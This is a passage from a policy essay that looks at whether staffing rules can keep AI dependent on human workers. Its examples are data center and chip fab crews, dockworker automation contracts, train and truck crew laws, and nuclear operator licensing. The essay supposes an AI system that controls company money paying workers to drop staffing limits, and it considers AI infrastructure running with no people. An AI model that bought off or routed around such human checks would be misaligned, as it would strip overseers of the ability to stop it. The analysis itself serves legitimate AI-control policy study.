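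One objection to a research cap is that it is hard to check. The same chips can serve customers one day and run experiments the next. A company could sell AI agents to its own subsidiary, have them do research there and record the work as serving customers. Catching this would take inspectors who understand what the chips are doing, while a construction site can be photographed by satellite. A research cap also lets the stock of chips keep growing, which is the overhang Davidson warned about in Plan A. The cap is the better targeted policy, but governments already know how to refuse building permits and don't yet have the inspectors to enforce limits on research.

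### The people inside

Building a data center employs far more people than running it. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical data center there has about 1,500 workers on site at the peak of construction and about 50 once it opens, half of them contractors. Meta has promised about 500 permanent jobs at Hyperion, its site in Louisiana, compared with about 5,000 at the peak of construction. Hyperion is supposed to draw at least 2 GW, which is at least 4 MW for each permanent job.

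Some of the permanent staff are security guards or managers. Technicians replace servers, drives and cables, while electricians and mechanics maintain the switchgear, backup generators, pumps and chillers. Robots are starting to take on the technicians' work, as Meta's trials and Microsoft's prototypes show. They have made much less progress with the power and cooling equipment, which is larger, more varied and more dangerous.

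A leading fab employs far more people than a data center. TSMC has planned for about 6,000 employees at its first three fabs in Arizona, or about 2,000 each. Few of them carry wafers, because vehicles on ceiling tracks already do that. Engineers adjust the chemical and optical steps, technicians clean and rebuild the machines, and other crews supply ultrapure water and gases. Equipment suppliers also keep specialists on site.

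Robots have only begun to do maintenance in chip factories. In December 2024 the equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a robotic arm on a cart that a technician has to bring to a machine and supervise in person. It replaces worn parts and tightens bolts more accurately than a person can, but it works only on certain machines.

In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. Within days American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese maker of memory chips. The company's expansion stalled, but its existing lines kept running, and it later resumed its advance with local engineers and more Chinese machines. This suggests that withdrawing outside specialists can greatly slow a chipmaker's growth but is much less likely to shut it down, at least while other people can learn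 their jobs. An AI system without human workers could not replace the specialists until robots could learn those jobs.

### A rule against unattended sites

Nobody seems to have proposed a law against data centers or chip factories that run without people. The nearest suggestion is a ban on dexterous robots, proposed by a reader of Understanding AI. Sanders's bill would require new data centers to create union jobs but sets no minimum number, so a site with ten union electricians might comply.

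Such a law could build on the ninety-day test, which covers any site that would keep more than half its output without people. Broken chips alone would seldom reduce a data center's output below that threshold. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had permanently disabled an eight-chip server, which is much worse than what happened, about 71% of the servers would still be working after ninety days at that rate.

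Microsoft has run a small data center with no people or robots on site. From 2018 to 2020 it left more than 800 servers in a sealed, nitrogen-filled cylinder on the seabed off Scotland. Nobody could reach the servers, yet they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. A ban on repair robots would have had no effect on that site. On land, a tripped breaker, a leaking pump or an empty fuel tank is more likely than server failures to stop an abandoned data center. A law to preserve leverage should therefore focus less on robots that swap servers and more on machines that maintain power and cooling. Whether it should also require human crews, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, is a separate question.

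Keeping people in those jobs would cost very little today. If Hyperion's 500 workers cost $150,000 each a year, the payroll is $75 million a year. A 2 GW site full of AI chips costs roughly $100 billion, or $20 billion a year spread over five years, so the payroll adds less than half a percent. For a $22 billion fab with 2,000 workers, payroll would add about 7% under the same assumptions.

The main reason to automate a data center is to reduce downtime, not to save on wages. If robots kept 1% more of the chips working by fixing faults in minutes instead of days, the gain would be worth $200 million a year, more than the whole payroll. The rule would therefore cost companies more as robots improved, and they would push hardest for its repeal just as it began to matter.

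A rule against unattended sites would attract different supporters from a moratorium. Mark McManus, who leads the American plumbers' and pipefitters' union, attacked New York's pause because it "kills good-paying union jobs", Inside Climate News reported. His members install and repair the cooling pipes that AI needs, so they hold some of the leverage that a safety policy would try to protect. A rule against unattended sites would let them continue that work. People who live next to a proposed data center would gain nothing from the rule, since a staffed site uses as much power and water as an unattended one.

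Requiring people to do the repairs in data centers currently costs companies too little to make moving abroad worthwhile. For fabs, Taiwan matters most because TSMC is based there. A Taiwanese law requiring people to do the repairs in fabs would preserve more leverage over AI than the same law in every American state, for as long as other countries' fabs remained behind Taiwan's.

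## Port contracts that limit automation

The labor contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts already forbids port terminals and cargo machines that run without people. The dockworkers won this ban because they could stop trade. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers instead accepted machines in return for money and job guarantees.

### The bargain of 1960

Before shipping containers, gangs of longshoremen moved most cargo by hand and lifted it aboard in slings. The West Coast union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had rules that limited the size of a sling load, set the number of men in a gang and required them to handle some cargo more than once. Its president, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues came to believe they could not hold off new machines indefinitely, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. They decided to sell the rules while they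 still had value.

The buyer was the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. Under the terms in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), employers could change how the work was done, bring in labor-saving devices and stop hiring men they didn't need. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until they settled the dispute.

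In return, employers would add $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement and guaranteed a minimum income if machines reduced the available work. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, and it didn't cover work lost to a fall in trade. If the union broke the agreement by striking, the fund could lose up to $13,650 a day.

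The conflict continued after the agreement. In July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen began a strike, mainly over mechanization, that closed the West Coast ports for 134 days in all. A court injunction interrupted the strike, and Congress passed an emergency law requiring arbitration.

The union conceded more in later contracts. *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2022) quotes a West Coast clause recognizing that robotics will replace "a certain number of equipment operators". The union gained training for displaced workers and, in 2008, the right to maintain and repair the automated machines. Two automated terminals opened in Los Angeles and Long Beach in 2016. A third project, at Pier 400 in Los Angeles, caused a much bigger fight in 2019 because it automated land where dockworkers already handled containers. A California bill to take decisions about such projects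 away from local port boards failed. In 2023 the union won a set number of mechanics for automated terminals but had less success in offsetting its earlier concessions, according to S&P Global.

The West Coast union thus gave up much of the driving and kept the repairs. This eliminates jobs, but the union keeps more leverage than the job losses suggest, because a terminal of self-driving machines still stops if nobody fixes them. However, the repair clause is mainly used to keep the work from other unions and contractors, and nobody has tested whether it also applies to robots that repair other robots.

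### Three days in October

A separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its 2018 contract banned fully automated terminals and allowed semi-automated equipment only after both sides agreed on staffing. When that contract expired, the union struck from October 1 to 3, 2024. The strike was the first coastwide stoppage there since 1977 and halted container work at 36 ports, while cruise ships, bulk cargo and military shipments kept moving, according to Rojas (2026), in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*.

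The strike ended when the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed on wages. The two sides extended the old contract to mid-January to negotiate over automation. The Maritime Executive reported that the ILA had declared it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. The final deal, however, allowed semi-automation. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the deal in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

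The contract raises the top basic wage by 62% over six years. The wage rose immediately from $39 to $45 an hour, reached $54 in October 2026 and will reach $63 in October 2029. The contract expires on September 30, 2030.

### What the contract forbids

The table summarizes the technology rules in USMX's *Master Contract*. Ship-to-shore cranes move containers between the ship and the dock, and yard cranes stack them on land.

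| Technology | Rule until September 30, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Banned |
| New yard cranes | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane while ship and truck work go on together |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Keep their current staffing |
| Other new technology | Allowed once both sides agree on staffing, or after arbitration |
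| Minor technology that affects no jobs | Allowed if a union and an employer representative both agree |

The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". This definition is weak on its own because one button press a day is arguably human interaction. The rule for new yard cranes is stronger because it requires the operator to control the container's vertical and horizontal movement when loading ships or serving trucks. But the operator can work remotely, so an AI could still take over the job. The ban on remote ship-to-shore cranes prevents this at the point where cargo enters and leaves the ship.

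The union doesn't have a complete veto over semi-automation. An employer who wants new equipment must first negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The whole process takes about seven months plus the hearing. The employer can't buy the equipment until the process is over, so it can't use money already spent as an argument for approval. The 2018 clause that Knatz and colleagues quote required agreement and mentioned no alternative, so the new wording looks slightly weaker.

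If an independent audit finds a breach, the terminal pays $10,000 a day into a fund for dockworkers. That is $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a terminal like Long Beach's automated one, which cost $1.3 billion. The more serious penalty is that the union may withhold labor if the operator refuses to acknowledge the breach. The contract forbids most other strikes during its term.

Semi-automation will therefore continue. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Labor Notes also reported that employers had promised an extra job for each semi-automated crane already in place, but the signed contract does not change staffing on existing rail-mounted cranes.

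The staffing rule for new cranes looks cheap. If ship and truck work overlap for 4,000 hours a year, an operator costs $216,000 per crane at the current top wage, before benefits and overtime. For Virginia's 36 new cranes, the total would be about $7.8 million a year, or a little over $2 for each of the roughly 3.5 million twenty-foot container units the port handles annually.

### Automated terminals are often slower

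Robots mostly haven't made ports much faster, which makes the ban on full automation less expensive. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity, and found that they were generally no more productive than conventional ones, as HANSA (2021) reported. Knatz and colleagues cite a McKinsey analysis in which a sample of automated ports was 7 to 15% less productive than conventional terminals. TraPac, one of the automated terminals in Los Angeles, planned for each ship crane to make 27 moves an hour, but each made only 20 in early results.

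Auditors working for Congress interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators and industry groups for GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024). Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. It could struggle in rain or fog and couldn't deal with unexpected problems. Another operator credited automation with making its terminal the most productive in the country. The auditors found too few studies to draw broad conclusions. Union-funded research by CENIT, a transport research center, found no evidence from existing terminals that full automation raises productivity, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation.

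Automated terminals can save labor even when their machines are slow. Martin Associates found that the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach handled nearly twice as many containers per paid union hour as the conventional ones between January 2019 and August 2021. Knatz and colleagues caution that those hours include jobs such as repairing truck trailers, so the figure reflects labor costs more than speed. Automated cargo equipment also requires a large investment, and some ports and operators told GAO that it could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be wearing out.

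Contracts seem to reduce the savings from automation. Knatz and colleagues surveyed managers at 32 of the world's 63 automated terminals and asked them to rate each benefit from 0 to 7. Lower labor costs scored an average of 6.33 at six Chinese terminals and 4.16 at six American ones, and the researchers attribute the gap largely to the strength of American unions. The samples are tiny, and the managers were judging projects their own companies had chosen.

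Both sides have also sponsored studies of how automation affects jobs. The Economic Roundtable, working for the ILWU, concluded that automation at the two Southern California terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. A study for the employers by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry found that paid union hours at those terminals had risen 31.5% since 2015, compared with 13.9% at the other terminals. AJOT, a trade publication, reported that the automated terminals handled far more containers per acre during the supply chain crisis of 2020 to 2022. Both studies could be right, because a terminal that attracts more traffic can add hours while using fewer workers per container.

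GAO found automated cargo equipment at four of the ten largest US container ports and at nine of ten large foreign ones. The people it interviewed attributed the difference to labor agreements, but also to smaller cargo volumes and the complexity of moving containers onto trucks and trains.

This evidence weakens the claim that the limits have cost ports a great deal. It also suggests that employers could accept the limits because the banned machines were often no better than the ones they already had. The same clause would cost employers much more if robots could do everything a dockworker does for less money. The port contracts therefore show that a limit can survive several rounds of bargaining when it costs employers little, but they are weak evidence that an expensive limit would last.

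### The power to stop a port

In Mohseni's model, interchangeable workers undercut one another. A union prevents this by bargaining for all of them together. The ILA agreement covers 24,000 container workers from Texas to Massachusetts, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. These workers may refuse to work for any shipping line or terminal that hasn't signed it, so a company can't escape the rules by leaving the employers' group.

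Delays at a port are expensive from the start because ships keep arriving. Cargo is also hard to reroute. An importer in New York can bring containers in through California and across the country by train, but that takes planning, and West Coast ports and railways have limited spare capacity. West Coast ports stayed open during the 2024 strike because their workers belong to a different union, but the strike lasted three days, which gave importers little time to use them.

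A dispute in Los Angeles and Long Beach in late 2026 showed how few people can have this kind of power. About 250 guards, roughly 2% of the ports' workers, control the terminal gates. Employers said a strike by the guards would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the ports' cargo (MarineLink, *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, 2026). The guards' union asked other maritime unions for support (Schuler, *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals*, 2026). If dockworkers refused to cross the picket lines, the guards would have more power.

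More than 110 trade associations urged the guards and their employers to settle (Schuler, 2026, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*). On November 21, the two sides reached a tentative deal, which the guards still had to ratify. Days earlier, employers had offered to raise average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 to $198,000 a year (gCaptain, 2026, *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal*).

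The guards also had some leverage over AI, because the record cargo passing through the ports that September included equipment for building AI data centers. A long strike could have delayed some of those projects, but it would not have shut down any AI system already running.

Dockworkers' power to strike also depends on when their contracts expire and whether the government intervenes. The main West Coast contract runs through 2028 and the East Coast one to 2030, and most strikes before then would breach them. The 1971 injunction shows that a government can order strikers back to work even when no contract forbids the strike. A dangerous AI system could appear at any time, so workers might be physically able to stop it without having the legal right to strike.

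### Technicians and robot repairers

Data center technicians and people who repair robots lack most of the dockworkers' advantages.

| | Dockworkers | Data center technicians | Robot repairers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | One main union per coast | Small crews split among many employers, mostly without a union | Scattered among robot makers, contractors and customers |
| Cost of a walkout | Starts the same day | Builds over weeks, unless power or cooling fails | Builds as working robots run out |
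| Ways around it | Distant ports with limited room | Other data centers with spare chips | Spare robots |

A data center can run for months without server repairs, so a strike by its server technicians would put little pressure on the owner at first. The owner could also send customers' requests to another site within seconds if it had spare chips there. Moving a large training run is harder because it needs thousands of connected chips. Electricians and cooling mechanics would have more bargaining power than server technicians.

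A strike by robot repairers would also take time to disrupt a site. Suppose each robot breaks down once every 100 days on average and the site has 20% more robots than it needs. If all the repairers walk out, the site still has enough working robots for about 18 days. During that time the owner can look for replacement workers or bring in robots from elsewhere. Repairers will have less bargaining power if robots learn to fix one another, which is also when a strike would matter most for safety.

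The specialists who maintain lithography machines seem closer to dockworkers in bargaining power, because they are few, hard to replace and concentrated in a handful of companies. A union of data center workers could gain similar power if it covered every site a company owned, because the company could no longer shift work to a site where nobody was on strike. The union would still have trouble with sites abroad.

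### Selling the veto

Dockworkers' unions have often agreed to allow machines in exchange for money. In November 1960, a month after the West Coast agreement, an arbitration board in New York set a fee for containers that people outside the ILA had packed or unpacked away from the pier. Shipping lines had to pay 35 cents a ton on conventional ships and $1 a ton on those most fully converted to carry containers. The current contract still includes two royalties of $1 a ton that go to dockworkers as extra pay, so they earn money from a technology that eliminated much of their old work.

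These bargains were reasonable for the people who made them. The 1960 guarantee protected the men then working on the docks, who had no duty to preserve jobs for strangers. But if a staffing rule is meant to keep AI dependent on people, selling it harms everyone who relied on that dependence, and most of them have no part in the negotiations.

AI companies could afford to pay workers far more than shipping lines did. At Hyperion, Meta might gain $200 million a year by using robots to reduce downtime, or $400,000 for each permanent worker. The company could offer each of them $300,000 a year to accept the robots and still profit, and few would refuse. An AI system that controlled a company's money could make the same offer.

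A safety rule would therefore need a minimum that neither employers nor workers could waive. Legislatures can set one, as some states have done for train crews, and leave unions free to bargain for more. Unions could still help enforce it, because their members are on site every day and would notice an illegal machine before an inspector did. The law could also protect workers who stop work when a regulator declares an AI system dangerous, even if their contract forbids strikes. The 1960 agreement included a narrow version of this protection, as longshoremen had to keep working during disputes unless there was a genuine threat to health or safety.

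## Crew and driver laws for trains and trucks

Workers can't give up a staffing rule set by law in exchange for money, as they can with a clause in their own contract. American states have used laws to keep crews on trains for more than a century, and California's legislature has twice tried to keep drivers in trucks.

### Two people on a train

The average American train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Eleventh Circuit, 2026). The engineer drives the train, while the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

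No federal regulation set a minimum train crew size until the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* took effect in June 2024. It requires two people on most trains but lets railroads apply to the agency to use one, or in some cases just notify it.

| Railroad | What it must do to run a train with one person |
|---|---|
| Small or mid-sized, already doing so for two years | Notify the FRA, adopt safety rules and fit an alerter |
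| Small or mid-sized, starting now without hazardous cargo | The same |
| Small or mid-sized, starting now with hazardous cargo | Get the FRA's approval |
| One of the largest freight railroads | Get the FRA's approval |

An alerter is a device that stops the train if the engineer no longer responds. The text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires only that a railroad assign two crewmembers to each train, so the second person doesn't have to sit in the cab. Some passenger and tourist trains are exempt, as are trains that a worker drives by remote control.

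A railroad that needs approval must submit a detailed risk assessment, and the public then has 60 days to comment. The FRA grants the request if it finds the plan "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew, and normally decides within 120 days. The rule therefore lets a railroad operate without the second crew member once it shows that equipment and procedures make up for the absence. That is sensible for a safety rule, but a rule meant to preserve human leverage would have to require the crew even when the machine was safer.

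### Thin evidence on both sides

The FRA took up crew size after a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, causing fires and explosions that killed 47 people. The agency proposed a two-person rule in 2016, dropped it in 2019 and revived it in 2022. The 2022 proposal received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favor.

The FRA relied partly on research into how engineers and conductors catch each other's mistakes. It also pointed to longer trains and to a rise of more than 40% between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error. Railroads now have positive train control, which automatically prevents many collisions and derailments caused by speeding, but the FRA listed eight of a conductor's safety tasks that the system doesn't perform. Railroad workers also contributed stories. One former engineer described a young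 child on the track who didn't react to the horn or bell, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention.

The FRA had no figures showing that trains with two-person crews crash less often than trains with one-person crews, and said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. In 2019 it had read much of the same research and concluded that the research did not justify a rule. Elizabeth Branch, the judge who dissented in the Eleventh Circuit case, noted that the study behind the claim about longer trains used data that ended in 2017, and that the FRA had not identified a single accident caused by having one person aboard instead of two. A larger crew also does not prevent every accident. The train that derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and spilled toxic chemicals had three people aboard.

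The railroads also couldn't show that the second person makes no difference. The largest railroads still run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so there is little to compare. The evidence seems good enough to justify caution about a big change, but not to show that conductors prevent many accidents.

### The railroads lose in court

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the court upheld it by two votes to one on August 11, 2026. The majority held that Congress had given the FRA wide discretion over safety, and that the agency didn't have to wait for crashes before acting.

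The judges also disagreed about cost. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for equipment and paperwork. It left out the wages of second crewmembers because railroads could avoid them by getting approval. The majority accepted this, partly for that reason, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted. Branch called it absurd and pointed out that the FRA had told the court it expected two people to remain the norm. She has the better argument, because the rule will preserve few jobs if the FRA approves most requests, and wages will be the main cost if it refuses most.

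Unions see a second crew member as common sense. The head of SMART, whose transportation division is the largest American rail union, argued this in FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. The railroads' associations said they were considering their options. The National Taxpayers Union objects that Congress declined to set a crew size and that one-person trains have run safely.

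President Biden's FRA wrote the rule, and President Trump's FRA defended it. The engineers' union, the BLET, gave the Trump administration full credit for doing so. But the rule is only a regulation, so a later FRA could repeal it if it gave good reasons, and courts might defer to that decision too.

### State laws and the firemen

States set crew sizes long before the FRA did. A 1907 Arkansas law required six people on long freight trains, including a fireman to tend the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no boiler to tend, but state laws and union contracts kept firemen on them. In 1963 Congress forced the railroads and unions into arbitration, and the arbitrators let railroads phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains. California voters repealed their state's crew law the next year. But the Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's laws in 1968, reasoning that legislators rather than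 judges should weigh the evidence.

Crew laws kept firemen on trains for about a decade after diesels had replaced most steam engines. A decade is a fairly long delay for a safety policy to achieve. But diesels didn't need anyone to shovel coal, so the firemen who kept their jobs had lost most of their power to stop a train by refusing to work.

Several states have passed new crew laws, including California in 2015, Colorado and Nevada in 2019, and Minnesota and Ohio in 2023. The federal rule may weaken them, because the FRA expects it to override state laws on crew size. A state that allowed no exceptions would then have to accept the exceptions in the federal rule.

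The FRA had already tried to override state laws in 2019, when it had no crew rule of its own. A different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out that attempt in 2021 because the agency gave no safety or economic reason for it. In FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*, the Association of American Railroads said its members were "frustrated and perplexed" by the decision.

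### Ore trains with nobody aboard

The mining company Rio Tinto has run iron ore trains without crews in Western Australia since 2018. The project cost about $940 million and needed approval from the national rail safety regulator. The trains are about 2.4 kilometers long, and controllers supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. The railway suits automation unusually well because one company owns the mines, the track and the trains, and the line crosses a thinly populated region. Rio Tinto saves time as well as wages because its trains no longer stop to change drivers.

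A strike by train drivers would no longer halt most of that ore, but a strike by mechanics and track workers still could, though more slowly. Leverage has therefore shifted from drivers to maintenance workers.

On a neighboring railway in November 2018, a driver working alone for the mining company BHP climbed down to inspect his train, and it rolled away without him. Controllers deliberately derailed it after about 92 kilometers. A second crewmember in the cab could have braked. A one-person crew may therefore be less safe than either a two-person crew or no crew, at least on a line built for automation.

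### California's truck bills

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed companies to test self-driving cars but not self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. In 2023 the legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human operator in every such truck even after the DMV allowed them on the roads. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the DMV already had the power to regulate the trucks. He vetoed a very similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. AB 316 had passed with far more than the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, but the legislature has not overridden one since about 1980.

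The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, argued that an 80,000-pound truck is too dangerous to run without someone who can take over, and that the bills would protect good jobs. Developers replied that computers don't get tired or drunk, and that long-haul companies struggle to keep drivers. Newsom's economic development office warned that the 2023 bill would push companies out of the state.

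In April 2025 the DMV proposed allowing self-driving heavy trucks on the roads in stages. Companies would test with a person aboard, then without one, and then apply to carry freight commercially, with 500,000 miles of testing required before each new stage. Like the FRA's approval process, this would make the human operator a temporary safeguard.

Federal trucking rules don't require a human driver. The Department of Transportation announced in 2018 that it would no longer assume that a truck's driver was human or on board. But an old rule requires drivers who stop on the roadside to set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which a truck with no one on board can't do. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Regulators refused in December 2024, but granted a waiver in October 2025 after Aurora sued.

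By then Aurora was hauling freight without a driver in Texas. It began between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and later added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Within weeks of the launch, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, though it maintained that the truck didn't need one. Another company, Kodiak, runs driverless trucks on private roads in the West Texas oil fields. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) described public wariness and lawsuits as the technology moved from testing into regular use.

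### The driver's share of a mile

The American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking industry research group, put the average cost of running a truck in 2024 at $2.26 a mile. Drivers' wages and benefits made up 99.5 cents of that, or 44%. Suppose an automated driving system, including remote support, costs 60 cents a mile.

| Cost per mile | Ordinary truck | Driverless truck | Automated truck with a required operator |
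|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator | $0.995 | $0 | $0.995 |
| Automated system | $0 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Everything else | $1.265 | $1.265 | $1.265 |
| Total | $2.26 | $1.865 | $2.86 |

The driverless truck saves 39.5 cents a mile, or 17%, which comes to $39,500 a year for a truck driven 100,000 miles. If an operator is required, the same technology raises the truck's annual cost by $60,000, and a company would buy it only if it saved that much on fuel, crashes or other expenses.

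Let d be the cost of the driver per mile, s the cost of the automated system per mile, and u any other savings per mile from automation. By automating, the company gains d + u − s per mile, but only u − s if a crew rule requires it to keep the driver. The rule removes the saving on drivers, which is usually the main reason to invest.

It also removes part of u. Federal rules let a truck driver drive at most 11 hours before a long rest, while a driverless truck could keep going for most of the day. The institute puts the cost of buying or leasing the truck and trailer at 39 cents a mile. A truck that covered more miles each year would spread that cost further, though it would also wear out sooner.

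The pressure on the rule grows as the technology gets cheaper. If the system's cost fell to 20 cents a mile, a driverless truck would save 79.5 cents a mile, twice as much as before, but an automated truck with an operator would still cost more than an ordinary one.

A second person on a train costs far less per ton of freight than a truck driver does. If a conductor costs $70 an hour and the train averages 25 miles an hour with 4,000 tons of freight, the conductor adds $2.80 a mile, or 0.07 cents per ton-mile. A driver whose truck carries 20 tons costs about 5 cents per ton-mile, roughly 70 times as much. This may help explain why railroads have tolerated two-person crews for decades while truck developers fought California's bills so hard. Technicians in a large data center are more like the conductor than the driver, since their pay is a tiny fraction of what the site costs.

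### How crew rules erode

The FRA can waive a crew requirement without repealing it. Its special approval only allows a crew to go from two people to one, but the agency can also waive its rules when it finds that doing so is in the public interest and consistent with safety. In January 2025 it cleared Parallel Systems to begin testing self-driving, battery-powered rail vehicles on short lines in Georgia. Such trials are a reasonable way to learn whether the technology works, and they also produce the evidence companies need when they ask for further exceptions.

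Freight companies can also avoid a state's rule by switching trucks at the border. On a trip of about 1,440 miles from Dallas to Los Angeles, only the last 225 or so are in California. If California required a driver, a company could run a driverless truck to the border and transfer the trailer to a truck with a driver there. At a saving of 39.5 cents a mile, the company would still save about $480 of a possible $570, minus the cost of the transfer. California's rule would protect local driving jobs but do little to discourage investment in driverless trucks.

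Freight can also move from rail to road. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* records the industry's warning that a two-person crew rule could cause a dramatic shift to trucks, increasing fuel use and demand for highways. A conductor's cost per ton of freight looks too small to cause that shift on its own. But if trucks went driverless while trains kept their crews, railroads would have a much stronger case for relief from the rule.

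A national rule for trucks would close the gap at California's border, but Congress may loosen the rules instead. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a House bill introduced in 2025, would override state laws that stop driverless trucks from crossing state lines.

Companies can also comply with a crew rule in ways that weaken the workers. In November 2026, workers at the Wheeling & Lake Erie, a regional railroad, struck for nine hours over crew reductions. The World Socialist Web Site's *Wheeling & Lake Erie railroad workers carry out nine-hour strike* (2026), which openly sides with strikers, reports that managers had used supervisors to run trains even though qualified, rested union members were available. Supervisors can drive a train safely, but they are less likely to stop it in a dispute with the company. A law meant to preserve workers' leverage would therefore have to specify who can serve on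 the crew.

The safety argument will probably weaken as machines improve. If driverless trucks turn out to crash less than trucks with drivers, a rule that keeps drivers for safety will lead to more deaths. Supporters could still argue that keeping AI dependent on people is worth those deaths, but they would have to say so openly, and Congress would have to agree. The Federal Railroad Administration couldn't require conductors solely for that purpose, because its powers come from a law meant to promote railroad safety.

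Even ordinary rail safety measures have trouble getting through Congress. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Environment and Public Works Committee, was leaning against adding a contentious rail safety measure to an extension of highway funding.

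## Licensed operators and minimum crews in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators set minimum crews for nuclear reactors and airliners to prevent accidents, not to protect jobs. They also test crew members individually and can take away their licenses. This makes nuclear power and aviation the closest models for a staffing rule for AI infrastructure.

### Who may work a reactor's controls

In the United States, a person needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate a reactor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), usually called Part 55, distinguishes operators, who may work the controls, from senior operators, who may also direct other operators. Candidates take a written exam on topics from reactor physics to emergency procedures. They then take a practical test, which includes a walk through the plant and usually a session on a simulator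 of its control room. The plant's owner can write the exams, but the NRC must approve them. A candidate can reapply two months after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after each later one.

A license covers only the plant it names and lasts six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. Operators also repeat their training at least every two years and take a practical test every year. Part 55 lists 27 exercises for this training. Operators practice twelve every year, including startup, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years, including a failure of an automatic control system.

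The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses* sets the smallest crew allowed on each shift. These are some of the combinations.

| Reactors on site | Control rooms | Reactors running | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

While a reactor is running, a senior operator must stay in the control room and another licensed person must stay at the controls. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that each site needs a second senior operator so that the shift supervisor can move around the plant.

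The NRC adopted these numbers in 1983, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, and about half the core melted. Although the operators had made the accident worse, the NRC responded by requiring more licensed people on each shift and better training for them.

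Industry standards endorsed by the NRC authorize the operator at the controls to shut a reactor down without their employer's permission whenever they judge its safety to be in jeopardy. Restarting is harder because a senior operator must be at the plant while it recovers from an unplanned shutdown. A leverage law could similarly let one person stop a machine but require more people to restart it.

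The NRC enforces its staffing rules even for short absences. Its *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes an incident at the Shearon Harris plant in November 1994, when both operators were out of the control room for four minutes and only a senior operator and three trainees remained. In 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

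### Twelve reactors, three operators

NuScale Power designed a plant in which one control room would run up to twelve small reactors. The 1983 table doesn't cover such a plant, but extending its pattern of one more operator for each extra reactor would have required about 13 operators, plus senior operators.

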